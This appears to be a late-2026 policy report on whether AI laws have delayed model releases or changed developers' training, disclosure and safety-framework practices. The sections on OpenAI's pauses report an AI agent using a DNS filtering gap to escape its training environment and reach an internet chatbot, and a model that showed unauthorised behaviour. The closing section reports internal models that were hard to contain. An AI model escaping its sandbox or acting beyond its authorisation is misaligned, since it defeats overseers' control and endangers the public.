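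Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September without the Siri AI assistant on EU iPhones. *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Apple had counted on customers' frustration to turn opinion against the regulator. In *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), mobiFlip suspects that the product wasn't finished, since the test version lacked many languages. The assistant was still missing in early November, although Apple was by then describing its talks with the EU as constructive.

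European Mac owners can use Siri AI, but iPhone owners cannot. The AI Act and the GDPR apply to both devices, so neither can easily explain the difference. The DMA can, because its access rules cover the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. It is also hard to argue that the assistant wasn't ready for France, since according to Aymeric it already answers in French on Macs. The DMA therefore probably contributed to the delay. Apple chose to wait because it disliked the terms, although, as Regnier says, it could have launched by giving competitors the access the Commission wanted.

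European organisations could not get Mythos 5.1 when it launched in September, another recent delay that the US government probably caused. In June, after the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, GovAI had already suggested that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. It also noted that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber had both gone only to selected organisations in early 2026.

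### Later in Europe or slower everywhere

A company can release a model late in one region without developing AI more slowly. If it launches a model in America in March and in Europe in June, it has still trained the same model, and it can start work on a successor in March.

Delaying a release only in Europe gives Europeans little protection from harms that cross borders. If Petrel could help someone make a dangerous virus, a criminal in Texas could use it from March, and the virus could spread to Europe. Ritchie and colleagues raise this problem for British law. Companies might leave the UK market rather than accept stricter rules, which could "deny UK citizens the technology's benefits without reducing global risks significantly". A regional delay does protect people from harms caused by local use, such as a chatbot mishandling its users' private messages. It therefore suits data protection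 regulators, who are mostly concerned with harms to individuals, better than it would suit a regulator worried about pandemics.

Regional delays could still slow development indirectly. A company that can't sell in Europe has less revenue to spend on its next training run, and adapting a product to EU rules takes engineers away from work on the next model. Neither effect is visible in the main cases. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model than Claude 3 Opus, in June 2024, about five weeks after Opus reached the EU web app. Meta finished Llama 4 and released it outside Europe.

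Evidence that regulation had slowed the pace would include a developer postponing a training run because of a law, or holding a finished model back from every market while it met a legal requirement. The US export controls of June 2026 came closest to holding a model back, since Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for customers everywhere, but they interrupted a model already in use.

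## Whether the frameworks have changed training and safety practice inside the companies

There is no public evidence that the AI Act, a US executive order or AISI has stopped, shrunk or postponed a training run. OpenAI halted training twice in 2026 and abandoned one run, but it cited its own safety concerns. Laws have had a clearer effect on what developers publish, especially the training data summaries that the AI Act requires.

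### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was slowing development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

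The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An AI agent in a closed training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot on the internet. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company stopped training and evaluating its newest models until 1 October. It also said it would begin a new run, with more measures to keep the model to its task, instead of restarting the affected run.

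On 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

No law clearly required any of these decisions. The pauses are consistent with OpenAI's promise under the EU's Code of Practice to hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, but the Commission may be unable to enforce that promise before release. OpenAI attributed the August pause partly to its own policy, which it first wrote before the AI Act became law.

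California's S.B. 53 may have mattered more. If OpenAI's published framework required a pause, the company could have faced a penalty under that law for not pausing. There is no sign that this risk was the deciding reason.

The pauses may also have set OpenAI back less than they normally would. In September the company was so short of computing power that it temporarily closed its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription to new customers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. He would have had less reason to want one if existing law had already limited how fast all the laboratories could develop AI.

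### What the pace of progress shows

Capability scores and investment figures for 2026 show no slowdown. In a brief of 11 November, Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, and the plans Fortune listed in October 2026 total as much as $740 billion for 2026.

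These figures can't show that regulation had no effect, because nobody knows how fast the companies would have advanced without it. The index is also too coarse to register a short pause. At 14 points a year, an 11-day halt by every frontier developer would slow its rise by about 0.4 points, while a single new model raised the record by five. Capital spending reflects what companies expect more than what happened to a particular training run, because they order chips and buildings well ahead and use them to serve customers as well as to train models.

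A six-month delay across the industry would amount to about seven points, which should be visible unless research sped up at the same time, as it may have. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated in November from OpenAI's data that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The figures therefore make a large slowdown unlikely, but faster research could have offset the effect of a modest one.

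A developer could also shrink a training run to stay below a legal threshold, and outsiders would struggle to tell. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold in S.B. 53, but the company probably did not limit their training to avoid the law, because it endorsed S.B. 53, published the framework the law requires and has since recommended a lower threshold.

### Summaries of training data

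The summaries of training data are the best evidence that the AI Act has changed developers' conduct. The duty to publish them began in August 2025, but little changed for several months. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, both companies described their training data very briefly, much as they had for earlier models, and in far less detail than the AI Office's template specifies.

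*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found four completed summaries, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of the summaries, counted them in mid-2026. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has continued the search and tracks the results in *GPAI Training Transparency*.

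| Date | Found | Leading developers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 summaries | None from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI | Blankvoort and colleagues |
| Mid-2026 | Summaries for 11 models | Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI | Maynard |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 summaries | Anthropic, Mistral and xAI now included | AIAL |
| Early December 2026 | 80 summaries, with 46 models still lacking one | All six | AI Accountability Lab |

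The counts aren't strictly comparable, and an early search may have missed a few summaries because they are hard to find. But the increase around August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine, suggests that the threat of enforcement did more to get summaries published than the duty alone.

The companies would almost certainly not have filled in the EU template for these summaries without the AI Act. California's own law on training-data disclosure doesn't explain them. OpenAI and Anthropic had already responded to that law in January with general descriptions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

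The leading developers' summaries are poor. Blankvoort and colleagues score each one on up to 242 criteria, such as whether it gives a contact for the developer, with more weight on the important ones, and convert the results into letter grades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share a summary that gets C and D+. Apertus, a Swiss public project, gets A and A+. The method treats optional fields as mandatory, so a low grade doesn't prove a breach of the Act.

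In August AIAL found that no developer had named in its summary the websites it collects data from, although the template asks for them. Most developers say they use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but don't say which version. A newspaper that has opted its articles out of data mining therefore can't use the summaries to check whether a developer respected the opt-out. The summaries also don't show whether the copyright duty has changed any model.

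### Safety frameworks before and after the law

The full frameworks and Model Reports are confidential, so nobody outside the AI Office can fully score how well companies follow the Code's safety chapter. Researchers have instead scored the public versions of the frameworks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the companies could have improved a good deal by copying each other.

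Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, a judgement the Code leaves mostly to developers. But the study measures what companies promise in writing, so a company could score badly and still test its models carefully.

Those scores are weak evidence of the AI Act's effect, because many of the documents were older than its duties. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares five companies' frameworks with the Code's measures, but only Google DeepMind's and xAI's dated from after 2 August 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) likewise concluded that the Code was too recent to have changed how much companies disclosed, though it had affected the substance of some disclosures. One of the index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the Code.

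The best study of how the frameworks have changed over time is Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares 12 pairs of successive frameworks. Suppose Corvane promised in its old framework to test a model each time the model's training compute doubled, but promises in the new one only to test "regularly". If Corvane doesn't mention testing when it describes the revision, Zhu counts the change as silent. If Corvane says only that it "updated its testing schedule", Zhu counts the change as partly announced, because readers can't tell that the promise got weaker.

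Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Where developers published an account of the revision, it omitted 30 per cent of material changes and only partly disclosed another 34 per cent. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold as research going about twice as fast as in 2020 to 2024. It later removed the number and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

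S.B. 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish and justify material changes. Companies left 60 per cent of changes unannounced or only partly announced in revisions before that date, and 67 per cent afterwards. The share of changes that weakened commitments fell slightly, from 78 to 72 per cent. There were so few revisions that neither difference is strong evidence of the law's effect. Zhu was also the only human coder and used language models for the first round of coding and the reliability checks.

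Meta, however, added 57 commitments in its 2026 revision. S.B. 53 is a more likely cause than the Code, which Meta refused to sign, but the study doesn't establish why Meta added them.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic says it now uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet S.B. 53 and "other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In the compliance framework, the company promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. Zhu says this promise follows the wording of S.B. 53 almost exactly.

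Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in February 2026 Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks, and references to cyber operations, from its voluntary policy. Its compliance framework for S.B. 53, as the company described it shortly before the law took effect, covers all three. The law therefore seems to have kept some commitments in place, at least on paper. It is less clear how much the law changed Anthropic's practice, since the company says much of the framework reflects what it had done for years. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of the framework, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

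The same revision removed the best-known promise in Anthropic's voluntary policy, a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) argued that some of the safeguards might be impossible without collective action, that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to act.

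Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have equivalent ones. They had already doubted that the company would pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular Risk Reports, which cover some models used only inside the company. The Risk Reports overlap with the reports that S.B. 53 and the Code require, so the legal duties may have made them easier to produce.

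No law prevented Anthropic from dropping the pledge, and S.B. 53 doesn't forbid developers from weakening their commitments. But Anthropic is still bound by its promise under the EU's Code to hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, which is a weaker version of the pledge it removed from its own policy.

The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor. If they are right, Anthropic's dropped pledge shows a drawback of having no binding rule for all developers. But a company can also use this argument to blame governments for a decision that suits its business. OpenAI's September pause is slight evidence against the argument, since OpenAI stopped alone for 11 days and still released a model in November that roughly matched the best. But the pause that Anthropic's old pledge might have required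 could have lasted far longer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

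Outside checks had been scarce until then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributed this partly to the lack of public information and of standardised external audits. Unlike a tester who receives a finished model for a week, an evaluator inside the company can see how staff use a model before release.

No law required or prevented these arrangements. The Code and the September accord with the White House both call for outside checks, but neither requires evaluators to work inside the company. The accord and the summer's break-ins probably both contributed to the arrangements.

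Companies can end an arrangement that no law requires. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. If the EU gave these teams a legal right of access, a company couldn't send them away after a critical report.

### Indirect effects

When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it argued that S.B. 53 would ensure commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". The company's revision of its own commitments, less than two months after the law took effect, partly tests that claim. Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause and explained why. But Zhu found that the company did not announce, or only partly announced, 58 of the revision's 86 material changes. One of the 58 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

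The law had limited reach over Anthropic's voluntary policy because the company used a different document to comply. Zhu proposes making developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. The AI Office could already compare versions for companies that signed the Code, because they must send the office each update.

Common standards may also make safety practices last longer. CSIS found that American and international rules repeatedly call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it, and assess and reduce risks. If California repealed its law, a company selling in Europe would still have to follow most of the same process.

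But common rules can also entrench low standards if they copy what the industry already does. Martino Lena objects that the AI Office has to enforce rules using definitions that developers partly set themselves. She suggests a public taxonomy that would make developers disclose choices such as when they stop testing, without telling them what to choose.

Lawsuits also put pressure on developers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Two days later OpenAI published new safeguards for research, internal use and release. They include training without an internet connection and a way to stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.

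The suit can't have prompted those safeguards, because OpenAI could hardly have built them in two days. Fear of being sued may still have influenced the company after the July break-in. If California wins, other developers will have a financial reason to secure their test environments. But courts usually act only after someone has been harmed, and the case is separate from the AI Act, the executive orders and AISI's work.

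### Stronger models that stay inside

On 24 November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones that had been hard to contain or control in tests. Axios said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

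All three frameworks mostly apply when a developer releases a model or consents to them, so a developer could follow them and still use a dangerous model internally to write code or train its successor. S.B. 53 does cover internal use, but only through the developer's own risk assessments.

Rules that apply at release could also encourage companies to keep models for internal use, though there is no evidence that this has happened. The employees were reportedly concerned about safety, and a company that withholds its best model loses far more in sales than it saves in paperwork. Companies could have more reason to withhold a model if it became more valuable for developing its successor than for serving customers.
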